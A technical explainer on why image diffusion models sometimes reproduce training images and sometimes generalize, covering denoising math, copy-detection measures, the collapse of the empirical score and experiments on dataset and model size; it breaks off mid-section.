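# When diffusion models generalize and when they reproduce their training images

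## How diffusion models make images, and how a copy is recognized

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. It uses a neural network, called the denoiser, that takes an image with random noise mixed into it and estimates the clean image. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all work this way.

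The denoiser learns from a fixed set of images, a few thousand in some laboratory experiments and more than two billion in the case of Stable Diffusion. Most generated images are new, but occasionally one is a near-copy of a particular training image, such as a photograph of a real person or a company logo. This is called reproduction, or copying, and memorization is the state of a model that can do it. Most users want generalization, which means producing new images that still look as if they came from the same source as the training images.

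### From noise to image

Each training step takes a clean image and adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to each pixel value. The width of that curve, its standard deviation σ, is the noise level. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses σ from 0.002 to 80, with pixel values that have a standard deviation of about 0.5. At σ = 80, the noisy image is practically indistinguishable from pure noise. Other formulations also scale down the pixel values as they add noise, which changes the formulas but little else.

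The denoiser, written D, receives the noisy image and the noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Training adjusts the network so that the squared error of this estimate becomes small on average:

loss = average of ‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖²

Here y is a training image and n is the noise. Many systems have the network predict the noise instead, but since the noisy image is the sum of the two, either prediction gives the other. The estimate that minimizes the squared error is a weighted average of the clean images that could have led to the noisy one. At high noise, this average is a blur close to the mean of the whole dataset. Karras and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles.

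The same estimate also supplies a direction. The score of a noisy image is the direction in which it becomes more probable, or in mathematical terms the gradient of the log-density of noised images. Nobody can write that density down for real photographs, but a denoiser that minimizes the loss makes this unnecessary:

score = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

The score is the denoised estimate minus the noisy image x, divided by the noise variance σ². Suppose a single pixel has a noisy value of 0.9, a denoised estimate of 0.5 and σ = 0.2. The score at that pixel is −0.4 / 0.04 = −10, and the negative sign means that slightly lowering the pixel's value would make the image more probable. Since the score can be computed directly from the denoiser, papers often switch between the two.

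Generation runs from high noise to low. The program draws a random image at the highest noise level, runs the denoiser on it, and moves the image part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate. It then runs the denoiser on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats the process until the noise level reaches zero. In the simplest version of the scheme that Karras and colleagues recommend, a step from noise level 10 to noise level 8 keeps 80 percent of the difference between the current image and the estimate. Karras and colleagues needed 35 runs of the network per image; Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, took 250 steps. In a deterministic sampler the starting noise determines the final image, while other samplers add a little fresh noise between steps. A newer formulation called flow matching looks different, but Bertrand and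 Massias (2026), in *Diffusion and Flow Matching*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat the two as equivalent, and the problem of copying is the same in both.

An additional input to the network, called the conditioning, determines the subject of the picture. The network receives it during both training and generation. It can be a class label such as "dog", or a caption that a separate language encoder has turned into a list of numbers. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

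Practitioners often strengthen the effect of the caption with classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the caption at random for a fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with a caption and without. During generation they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

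guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with caption − w × prediction without caption

Guidance is off when w = 0. Raising w improves individual images but makes the set less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with an artificial example of three classes of points, where stronger guidance moves each class away from the others and squeezes it into a smaller region. Papers define the guidance weight differently. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, uses a weight equal to 1 + w, so a weight of 1 there means no guidance.

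### Deciding that an output is a copy

A generated image hardly ever matches a training image pixel for pixel, so counting copies requires choosing a tolerance, and the choice depends on the purpose of the count. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023, usually cited as Carlini et al.) were concerned with privacy and wanted a definition that few people could dispute, so they counted an output only if the whole image was nearly identical to a training image. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognizable Obama, but they did not count it because even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away on their scale. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) were concerned with intellectual property disputes and counted an output if any object in it,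 in the foreground or the background, appeared identically in a training image. They concede that the required level of similarity is subjective.

Nasr and colleagues measured the distance between two images by squaring the difference at every pixel value, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result lies between 0 and 1. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. A training image counts as extracted if an efficient procedure that does not receive the image as an input produces an output within a set distance of it. They set that distance at 0.15 for Stable Diffusion, which is strict enough to miss some near-copies. When they inspected the thousand most suspicious outputs by eye, they found 13 more.

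It can also rate different images as similar. Many outputs of Stable Diffusion were close to one another only because they had the same grey background. When comparing outputs, Nasr and colleagues therefore divided each image into 16 tiles and used only the tile that differed most.

On CIFAR-10, the plain distance failed to identify copies reliably. The team generated about a million images from models they had trained on this dataset and looked for training images within a distance of only 0.05. Nearly all the matches showed blue sky or green landscape. One output, a new image of sky, lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many others, since one expanse of blue is much like another. Another output lay 0.07 from its nearest training image and was a true copy, because almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. Any fixed threshold loose enough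 to catch this copy would also catch the new image of sky.

A copy therefore differs from other generated images in lying *unusually* close to one training image. Nasr and colleagues measure this by dividing the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest ones. If the sky's 50 neighbours all lie at about 0.06, it scores about 2. If the copy's neighbours average 0.2, it scores 0.7, so a low score now indicates a copy.

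A simpler version of the same idea has become common in experiments on small datasets. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) count an output as memorized when its distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. Bertrand and Massias trace the rule to a 2023 workshop paper by Yoon and colleagues, and add that both the distance and the factor can vary. The sky has a ratio close to 1, so it counts as new. If the copy's second neighbour were at exactly 0.2, its ratio would be 0.35, just above the threshold, and it would also count as new. The one-third threshold is a convention, and fairly strict. The test can also miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains the same picture twice, a perfect copy is equally near to both, so the ratio is undefined or close to 1 and the copy is not detected.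 A single duplicate has much less effect on an average over 50 neighbours.

Pixel distances have another weakness, which matters more for large photographs. Mirroring or cropping a picture increases the distance sharply, though any viewer would call it the same picture. For this reason, most work on large models relies on SSCD, a copy-detection network from Meta. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues developed it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) for content moderation, where the task is to recognize a banned image after someone has altered it. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so neighbouring frames of a video do not qualify.

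SSCD turns each image into a descriptor, which is a list of 512 numbers in the public version. *MONET* (2026) used that version to remove near-duplicates from its dataset. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their descriptors, with a maximum of 1. To train SSCD, Pizzi and colleagues made two altered versions of every image, using crops, flips, colour changes, blur, and pasted text or emoji. They then adjusted the network until the descriptors of two versions of the same image were close together and those of different images were far apart. An additional term in the loss spreads the descriptors more evenly, so that one similarity threshold can work for many kinds of pictures.

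Somepalli and colleagues applied SSCD to diffusion models after comparing ten networks on ten datasets. It did best on the five datasets they had made by pasting parts of one image into another or painting a new scene around a fragment. For each output, they looked up the most similar training image, and they found a significant amount of copying above a similarity of 0.5. Marion and Wu use a threshold of 0.6 and report the share of outputs above it.

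These cut-offs are not fully reliable. A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), found that several of its high scores came only from simple textures, a milder form of the blue-sky problem. *MONET* shows false matches among images that follow a common template. One safeguard, already used in the 2022 paper, is to measure how similar the training images are to each other. If the outputs are no more similar to the training images than the training images are to each other, the model is not copying on average, whatever the absolute scores. The other safeguard is to inspect the images by eye, as the careful studies do.

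### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu separate two qualities that the word "generalization" tends to combine. Novelty means that the outputs are not copies of training images. Fidelity means that they are of good quality and follow the distribution from which the training images came. Generalization requires both. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, so a low count of copies is not enough to make a model good. A model that outputs its training images has high fidelity but no novelty. Bertrand and Massias list diversity as a further requirement. Without it, a model could generalize by this definition while making new and convincing pictures of only a few scenes.

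The usual measure of fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It measures the overall distance between the features that Inception, an image-recognition network, extracts from a set of generated images and those it extracts from a set of real ones. A lower score is better. Karras and colleagues, for instance, compare 50,000 generated images with all the real images available. FID cannot detect a copy because it doesn't compare individual outputs with individual training images.

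Comparing a model's FID on training and test images does not reveal whether it has copied its training data. In other areas of machine learning, the standard way to detect a model that has merely stored its training data is to test it on data it did not train on. The equivalent here would be to compute FID once against the training images and once against a separate set of test images, then look for a gap. But training and test images come from the same source, so the two collections lie close together. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the generated images to one collection can differ from the distance to the other by no more than the distance between the two collections. FID as usually reported is the square of such a distance, but the comparison still fails to detect copying. For example, a model that outputs every training image exactly once has an FID of zero against the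 training set, and its FID against the test set is only the small difference between two samples from one source, so it scores very well on both.

Experiments show that FID can miss copying. Marion and Wu found little or no difference between the two versions of FID throughout training, even as their models went from producing new images to producing copies. Bonnaire and colleagues measured FID against 10,000 test images and found that it stayed flat while the share of copies began to rise. In Somepalli and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a little duplication in the training data even improved FID, and they suspect that a model gets its best FID when it has memorized its dataset perfectly. The denoising loss on test images does respond to memorization, but according to Marion and Wu it is a poor measure of how good the images look. Researchers therefore report FID alongside a count of copies.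 Marion and Wu consider finding a single measure of both image quality and memorization an open problem.

The training loss is computed over a finite set of images, and its exact minimizer, the empirical score, leads generation back to those images. Bonnaire and colleagues point out that avoiding this would require a dataset whose size grew exponentially with the number of pixel values. Yet most outputs of real models are not copies. In their 2023 paper, Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 user-written prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and searched about 400 million training images for matches. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2 percent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. A few of these were false alarms, but the true rate is probably higher, because the search covered only around 40 percent of the training set and SSCD misses some copies. Even if the rate were several times as high, the great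 majority of outputs would still be new.

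## Why a perfectly trained model could only copy

The empirical score is a short formula that anyone with the training images can evaluate without training a network. Sampling with it reproduces those images, so a model can make new ones only to the extent that it fails to minimize its training objective.

### The optimal denoiser averages the training images

Consider one noisy image x at noise level σ. In principle it could be a noisy version of any of the n training images, since a bell curve never drops quite to zero, but a nearby image is a much likelier origin than a distant one. The likelihood that training image xᵢ turns into x is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). The optimal denoiser averages the possible originals, each weighted by its probability:

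D(x; σ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, call wᵢ the posterior weight of image i. The weights add up to 1. Subtracting x from the weighted average of the training images and dividing by σ² gives the empirical score. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derive the same function from the distribution of the noised training images. Adding noise spreads each training image into a Gaussian cloud centred on that image, so the noised training set is a mixture of n Gaussians. The empirical score is the gradient of the logarithm of that mixture's density. If the model also receives a caption, the average includes only the training images with that caption.

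The ratio of two weights depends on how much closer x is to one image than to the other:

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp((‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²) / 2σ²)

This ratio grows during generation for two reasons. First, the noise level falls, which magnifies any given difference in distance. Second, each step moves x towards the weighted average. The nearest image has the largest weight in that average, so x moves closer to it and its weight rises further. This continues until one image has practically all the weight.

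A dataset of two single-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, is small enough to work through by hand. The two weights are proportional to exp(−(y − 1)² / 2σ²) and exp(−(y + 1)² / 2σ²), and after cancelling the common factors the optimal denoiser is

D(y; σ) = tanh(y / σ²)

At y = 0.3 and σ = 1 the weights are about 0.65 for +1 and 0.35 for −1, so the estimate is 0.29, a compromise between the two. At the same y with σ = 0.3, the weight of +1 is 0.999 and the estimate is 0.997. Running the simple sampler from the previous section, starting at y = 0.3, gives this sequence:

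| Noise level σ | Current value y | Estimate tanh(y / σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The value y hardly moves at first, while the estimate climbs. By σ = 0.4 the estimate is almost +1, although y is still less than halfway there. Any positive starting value ends at +1 and any negative one at −1.

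With real images the weights become lopsided at much higher noise, because the squared distance adds up over thousands of pixel values. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5, two random CIFAR-10 images differ by about 1,536 in squared distance. A noisy version of one is closer to its original than to the other image by about that amount. At σ = 5, ten times the standard deviation of the pixels, the noisy picture looks like static to a person, but the original still typically outweighs the other image by a factor of e³⁰·⁷, or about 20 trillion.

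### Noise, choice of class, collapse

Biroli and colleagues divide generation under the exact empirical score into three regimes. At first the image is essentially noise moving at random and could still become anything. Then its class is settled, for instance pandas or seashores, but it isn't yet tied to any particular training image. Finally it moves toward one training image and ends as a copy of it. They call the transition from noise to a class "speciation" and the transition to a single image "collapse".

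If the dataset is large enough, the noised training set and the noised source distribution are practically the same until collapse, so even the exact empirical score behaves like a proper generative model up to that point. But the image is still noisy when collapse happens.

Their formulation measures noise by a time t. After time t the original pixel values have shrunk by a factor e⁻ᵗ and the added noise has variance 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, so generation runs from large t down to zero. Speciation happens at t = ½ log Λ, where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. At roughly this time, the noise becomes weak enough for the difference between two classes to stand out. In a model with two clusters of data, the score contains a tanh, as in the single-pixel example, but with the cluster centres in place of the two training points.

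To test this on real networks, Biroli and colleagues interrupted generation partway, duplicated the half-finished image and let both copies continue with different random noise. When they interrupted early, the copies ended in the same class half the time, as expected by chance. When they interrupted late, the copies nearly always agreed. The change came near the predicted time on five image datasets, which is good support for a formula that uses one measured number. They repeated the experiment for collapse, checking whether both copies ended on the same training image, with 2,000 training images from ImageNet and 200 from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The theory again predicted the time well.

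### How many images would prevent collapse

For data in Gaussian clusters, the paper gives the collapse time as

t_C = ½ log(1 + s² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

where n is the number of training images, d the number of pixel values per image and s the standard deviation within a cluster. Biroli and colleagues derive it with methods from the physics of glasses, at a physicist's level of rigour, but they also offer an argument from volumes that needs only a few lines.

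In many dimensions, nearly all noisy versions of an image lie at a distance of about σ√d from it. They occupy a ball whose volume is proportional to σᵈ, so n separate balls have a total volume proportional to nσᵈ. The noisy versions of all the images that the source could produce occupy a volume proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2). At high noise the balls around the training images are large enough to overlap and cover this whole region. At low noise they leave gaps, and a noisy training image lies in one ball only. Collapse begins where the two volumes are equal:

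nσᵈ = (s² + σ²)^(d/2), and therefore σ_C = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

This is the same formula as the one for t_C, converted to a noise scale on which the pixel values do not shrink.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 pixel values, so n^(2/d) is about 1.007. Collapse then begins at σ_C ≈ 11.9 s, when the noise is still about twelve times as strong as the variation in the pictures. With s = 0.5, that is a noise level of about 6, while generation runs from 80 down to 0.002. Doubling the dataset to 100,000 images barely helps, lowering the factor from 11.9 to 11.5. Delaying collapse until the noise is only as strong as the variation in the pictures requires n^(2/d) = 2, which means n = 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶² images. Under the exact empirical score, the dataset has to grow exponentially with the number of pixel values, which is the curse of dimensionality for diffusion models. Even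 then, collapse is only postponed, because every finite dataset has gaps at zero noise.

The calculation treats pixel values as independent, which is too pessimistic for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur in a photo collection. A common idealization is that images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) recomputes the collapse time for this case. If the manifold is a flat p-dimensional subspace, n^(2/p) replaces n^(2/d), so the number of images needed to delay collapse grows exponentially with p instead of d. Suppose, for illustration, that p were 30. Then about 33,000 images would be enough to delay collapse until the noise matched the variation along the manifold, instead of 10⁴⁶².

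Measurements on real images support this. On a subset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Dodson and colleagues found that the largest weight reaches 0.95 on average at a noise level of around 2.25. The formula for independent pixels predicts collapse at about 7.4 for that subset. The two criteria differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but real images seem to collapse later than independent pixels would. A noise level of 2.25 is still more than four times the standard deviation of the pixels, so the outcome is settled long before a recognizable picture appears.

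### The middle noise levels decide

A trained network only approximates the exact formula, so its copying may not resemble the formula's collapse. Dodson and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. They trained one model on all 50,000 images and another on 1,000, and computed the exact optimal denoiser for the same 1,000. By the one-third rule, 92.2 percent of outputs from the model trained on 1,000 images were copies, compared with none from the model trained on 50,000.

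They then generated images with the small-data model, but replaced it with the large-data model in one band of noise levels. They also tried the reverse.

| Band where the other model took over | Small-data model: copies | Large-data model: copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| high noise, σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| middle, σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| low noise, σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

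The model that handled the middle band determined whether the output was a copy. The result is clear, but it comes from only 256 generated images per condition and one dataset of very small images, and the middle band is wide.

In a second test, the team added noise to photographs that the models had never seen, denoised them in a single step and checked whether the result was close to a training image. At noise levels below 0.3, the exact optimal denoiser's result nearly always was. The small-data model's result was close to a training image most often at noise levels between about 1.1 and 5.3, in roughly 26 percent of cases, and almost never at very low noise. So a network that copies more than nine times out of ten can still be far from the empirical optimum over much of the noise range.

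Dodson and colleagues explain this by two conditions that must hold together. One training image must have most of the weight, because otherwise even the optimal denoiser does not copy. The noisy training images must also cover the region that new images pass through, because otherwise training does not determine what the network does there. At high noise, the coverage is good but the weight is spread over many images, and the optimal denoiser is close to a linear function of the noisy image that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. At low noise, a single image has all the weight, but the noisy training images occupy thin, separate shells. A noisy version of a new photograph falls outside these shells, where the network's response depends on its architecture and training procedure. Both conditions hold only at intermediate noise levels.

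This account fits the collapse picture. Once the middle noise levels have moved an image close to a training image, even a harmless denoiser at low noise will just clean up what it receives. Dodson and colleagues say they cannot yet explain theoretically why generalization also seems to arise at the middle noise levels.

### Why overfitting is not harmless here

In much of deep learning, large networks can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still perform well on new ones. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Denoising is regression with a squared error, so one might expect the same of diffusion models.

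The model should learn the true score, which is the score of the noised source distribution, but this function does not minimize the training loss. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that at every noise level, the true score has a higher training loss than the empirical score. The gap is exactly the Fisher divergence between them, which is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over noisy training images.

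The gap is large at low noise. Near a training image, the empirical score points back at that image, and its squared length is about d/σ². If pixel values vary independently with standard deviation s, the squared length of the true score is about d/s². At σ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the empirical score's squared length is therefore about 25 times larger. For data in well-separated clusters, Ye and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least in proportion to d/σ² plus the total variance within a cluster, unless the number of images is exponential in d. A perfect model of the source would therefore have a higher training loss than one that copies, so a strong optimizer will push a flexible enough network towards copying.

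If the empirical score and the true score are far apart, no network can be close to both, whatever its architecture. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) show this in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. It holds because the squared distances from any function to two others add up to at least half the squared distance between those two. They use a related argument to derive a minimum number of training images for both errors to be small, n ≥ (8√d·σ)^(−d′/2), where d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data and σ is a low noise level that depends on the training set-up.

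The bound is exponential in d′, but its constants are loose. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, a noise level of 0.002 and an assumed 30 intrinsic dimensions, it requires only about six images. The inequality and the experiments are stronger evidence for practical settings.

Farghly and colleagues also show where the analogy with regression fails, using a linear model with fewer training images than dimensions. In ordinary regression, such a dataset leaves many directions undetermined. The perfect fit with the smallest coefficients ignores those directions, which does little harm if they don't affect the answer. In denoising, the added noise extends in every direction, so the loss determines the solution in all of them. Where the training images happen not to vary, the optimal linear denoiser treats all variation as noise and removes it. If new images vary in such a direction with a standard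 deviation of 0.5, and the noise level is 0.1, the correct denoiser keeps 96 percent of the value and the fitted one keeps none of it.

The number of noise draws per image also matters. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard training run on CIFAR-10 pairs each image with about 2,000 different draws of noise. Denoising resembles ordinary regression when each image has one draw, but with thousands, the network trains on the whole cloud of noisy versions around each image. Large networks still tend to settle on well-behaved solutions, but this tendency now smooths over the noise draws, which brings the network closer to the empirical score. Urfin and colleagues call the result malign overfitting.

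Unlike Farghly and colleagues, they find double descent when they fix the number of noise draws, meaning that the error on new data rises and then falls again as the model grows. But after very long training without regularization, the error settles above its earlier minimum, so both papers conclude that the overfitted model is worse.

A diffusion model can overfit and fail to generalize without copying its training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. In its theory, the training loss can fall to nearly zero while the model still generates no training images. The network fits the data through narrow bumps around the noisy training images, and generation never visits these bumps. Elsewhere, the network loses what it had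 learned about the covariance of the data, and its score degrades to that of pure noise. These networks can generate at most a Gaussian approximation of their data, so they are far from working image generators, but the result shows that a low training loss does not necessarily imply copying.

### What each score requires of a network

To reach the empirical score, a network must also be able to represent it. Ye and colleagues construct simple feedforward networks that approximate the empirical score and the true score to within an error ε. In their construction, the number of parameters needed for the empirical score grows in proportion to the number of training images, apart from logarithmic factors, while the number needed for the true score does not depend on the number of images.

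The theorem only gives network sizes that are sufficient to approximate the true and empirical scores, so it does not rule out a smaller network for the empirical score. The sufficient size for the true score is roughly ε^(−d/2β), where β measures how smooth the source distribution is. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 and β = 2, this is about 10⁷⁶⁸ parameters, far more than the construction for the empirical score needs with 50,000 images. The construction for the true score is compact only in that its size does not grow with the dataset.

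Their result on steepness is more convincing. When the training images are far apart compared with the noise, the maximum steepness of the empirical score grows at least in proportion to the smallest squared distance between two training images, divided by σ⁴. Halfway between two training images, a tiny change in x switches which of them the score points to. In the single-pixel example, the slope of the empirical score at y = 0 is 1/σ⁴ − 1/σ², which is 112 at σ = 0.3. If the two training values had come from a bell curve with variance 1, the slope of the true score would be less than 1 in magnitude at every noise level.

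Biroli and colleagues used training sets of 200 to 2,000 images for their collapse measurements because, with more images, the network could no longer reproduce the exact score's abrupt changes at low noise.

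## Dataset size and model size

Training on more images can make a diffusion model generate new pictures instead of copies, even with the same network and loss. For small photographs, this change happens somewhere between a hundred and a hundred thousand training images, depending on the network. These numbers are far smaller than the number needed to delay collapse in the calculation for independent pixels.

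### Two sets of faces

The best-known demonstration is in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023). They trained denoisers on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. Each denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network that condenses an image in stages and then expands it again. It had 7.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained each denoiser for 1,000 passes through its dataset, and the datasets ranged in size from one face to 100,000.

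The first experiment compared the denoising error on training faces with the error on faces the network had never seen. A network trained on a single image denoised that image very well but did badly on all others. As the dataset grew, the training error generally rose and the test error fell, and at 100,000 images the two were practically equal at every noise level.

The main experiment used two networks, each trained on a different set of faces. The sets did not overlap, and near-duplicates had been removed. Each network then generated an image, starting from the same noise.

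| Faces in each set | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each reproduced a face from its own set |
| 1,000 | Each produced a near-copy from its own set, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Both produced nearly the same face, which resembled no image in either set |

Even at 100,000 training images, the two networks sometimes produce different faces from the same starting point, diverging about halfway through generation.

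The team repeated the experiment with photographs of bedrooms and with a simpler convolutional network of 700,000 parameters, and found the same transition. With bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per set were enough for close agreement. On the larger bedroom pictures, networks trained on 100 images produced images made of patches from several training images. Larger pictures need more training data, but the amount needed does not grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Going from 80 to 160 pixels per side increased it much less than going from 40 to 80. The team enlarged the network along with the pictures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of picture size.

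### What the agreement proves

If two networks trained on different faces generate nearly identical pictures, that is stronger evidence of generalization than equal training and test error. Equal error only means that the averages match, and two networks with the same average error could still make different mistakes, depending on their training images. Over many denoising steps, those differences would normally lead to different pictures. If the final pictures are nearly identical, the networks must have learned nearly the same function, at least in the region that generation passes through, and the choice of 100,000 training faces must have had little effect on it.

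A denoiser's error combines variance, which changes with the training sample, and bias, which does not. The experiment shows that variance has almost vanished, but it cannot detect bias, because two denoisers that always returned the same average face would agree perfectly and be useless. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the quality of the generated faces as a sign that the bias is small, but acknowledge that good-looking images do not guarantee it.

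Some of the agreement has a simple explanation. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, compared trained networks with the best linear denoiser, which depends on the data only through their mean μ and covariance Σ:

D(x; σ) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

Two random halves of a large face collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers generate nearly the same pictures. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on two sets of 30,000 faces, and their outputs visibly resembled those of the linear denoisers. When they split the faces so that the two sets differed in mean or variance along one direction, the networks' outputs were much less similar to each other. Outputs closer to the linear prediction were more similar across the two sets, but the correlation was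 only 0.24, so the linear account is incomplete.

The similarity between the two networks' outputs also depends on the noise added during sampling. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' sampler adds fresh noise at every step, and they gave both networks the same sequence. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the experiment with the original 100,000-face networks and varied the starting noise and the added noise separately. The cosine similarity of the outputs averaged 0.91 with the same added noise and 0.02 with different added noise. When the added noise was the same, changing the starting noise only lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.89. Replacing a fifth of the added-noise sequence changed the result most when the replaced part was in the middle of generation, which is consistent with the importance of the middle noise levels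 for copying.

The networks trained on 100 faces also shared the same noise but produced different people, so shared noise cannot fully explain the agreement. The agreement also appears with deterministic samplers, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues used for the 32-pixel bedrooms and Wang and colleagues used for their faces.

Emmerling and colleagues also found that two networks, each trained on only 500 butterfly pictures, produced very similar images when given the same noise. The networks had made just 50 passes through their data, so they may not have begun to copy it. Even so, agreement between two networks does not prove that their datasets were large.

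How closely two networks agree also depends on the noise level. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) gave the same noisy images to pairs of networks trained on separate sets. With up to 1,000 training images, the networks still changed heavily noised images in similar directions, but at noise levels of 0.01 and below their directions were almost unrelated. With 10,000 or more training images, the cosine similarity of the directions never fell below about 0.55. Networks that copy their training images can therefore still share the coarse structure of faces.

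*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) replaces the comparison of pairs with a single measure of how much a model's outputs reveal about its training set. This measure follows a predictable law as the dataset and the model grow.

### How much a given model can memorize

In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) define effective model memorization as the largest number of training images at which at least 90 percent of a model's outputs are copies by the one-third rule. They estimated it by training the same model on subsets of different sizes and interpolating.

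Gu and colleagues started from the model of Karras and colleagues. Trained in the usual way on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it produced no copies among 10,000 outputs at any point in training. With 10,000 or 20,000 training images, the share of copies stayed close to zero, and with 5,000 or 2,000 it was noticeable. Gu and colleagues then trained the model for ten times as long, or 40,000 passes through the data. With 1,000 training images, more than 90 percent of outputs were now copies, but with 5,000 the model still failed to reproduce many of the training images. They kept the longer training for the rest of the study and changed one thing at a time.

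| Model and data | Images it can memorize |
|---|---|
| Basic model, 32 × 32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| Same model, 16 × 16 pixels | slightly over 4,000 |
| Same model, 8 × 8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| Width 320 instead of 128 (219 million parameters) | about 5,000 |
| 12 blocks per resolution instead of 2 (138 million parameters) | between 1,000 and 2,000 |

The exact empirical score leads to copies at any resolution, so the effect of resolution must come from how well the network approximates that score. Increasing the variety of the training images by drawing them from ten classes instead of one lowered the number surprisingly little.

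Wider networks always memorized more. Adding depth increased memorization up to six blocks per resolution and then began to reduce it, and Gu and colleagues mention that even deeper networks may fail to train. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many images a network can memorize.

Details of the architecture can matter as much as size. Gu and colleagues trained two standard versions of the U-Net on the same 1,000 images. The first copied training images in more than 90 percent of its outputs, and the second in about 45 percent. The first had nine skip connections, which carry information from early layers straight to late ones. When the researchers removed eight of them, copying stayed at 90 percent or more, as long as the remaining one worked at the full 32-by-32 resolution. Replacing the usual encoding of the noise level with one based on random Fourier features also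 clearly reduced copying.

Weight decay also reduced copying. This standard technique keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero during training, but doesn't change how many there are. Diffusion models are usually trained without it, and small amounts had little effect. With 2,000 training images, a setting of 0.01 reduced copying from 61 to 36 percent, and 0.05 reduced it to 0.03 percent.

*Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that memorization and generalization are mutually exclusive in diffusion models, whereas other deep learning models can show benign overfitting, in which they memorize their training data and still generalize. Gu and colleagues summarize the hypothesis as saying that a diffusion model generalizes because it fails to memorize, and that it fails to memorize when the dataset is large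 and the network is comparatively narrow. A single model may even copy training images from some classes and generalize on others. The hypothesis fits the CIFAR-10 results, but it does not explain why a model that cannot store its training images should produce good new images instead of poor ones.

### Comparing the cost of two solutions

In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) consider a model too small to store every training image. It can store as many as possible and do badly on the rest, or it can learn the source distribution and do moderately well on all of them. They hypothesize that training settles on whichever gives the lower training loss. A larger model can store more images, which lowers the loss from storing, so above some size training should favor storing images over learning the distribution.

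Calculating that size requires data whose true distribution is known, so the training set consists of n points in d dimensions drawn from K Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation s. The denoiser is the exact optimal denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussian clusters, whose centres and common width can be adjusted in training. M is the size of the model. With M = K, the model can match the true distribution, and with M = n, it can put a cluster of zero width on each training point and reproduce the whole training set.

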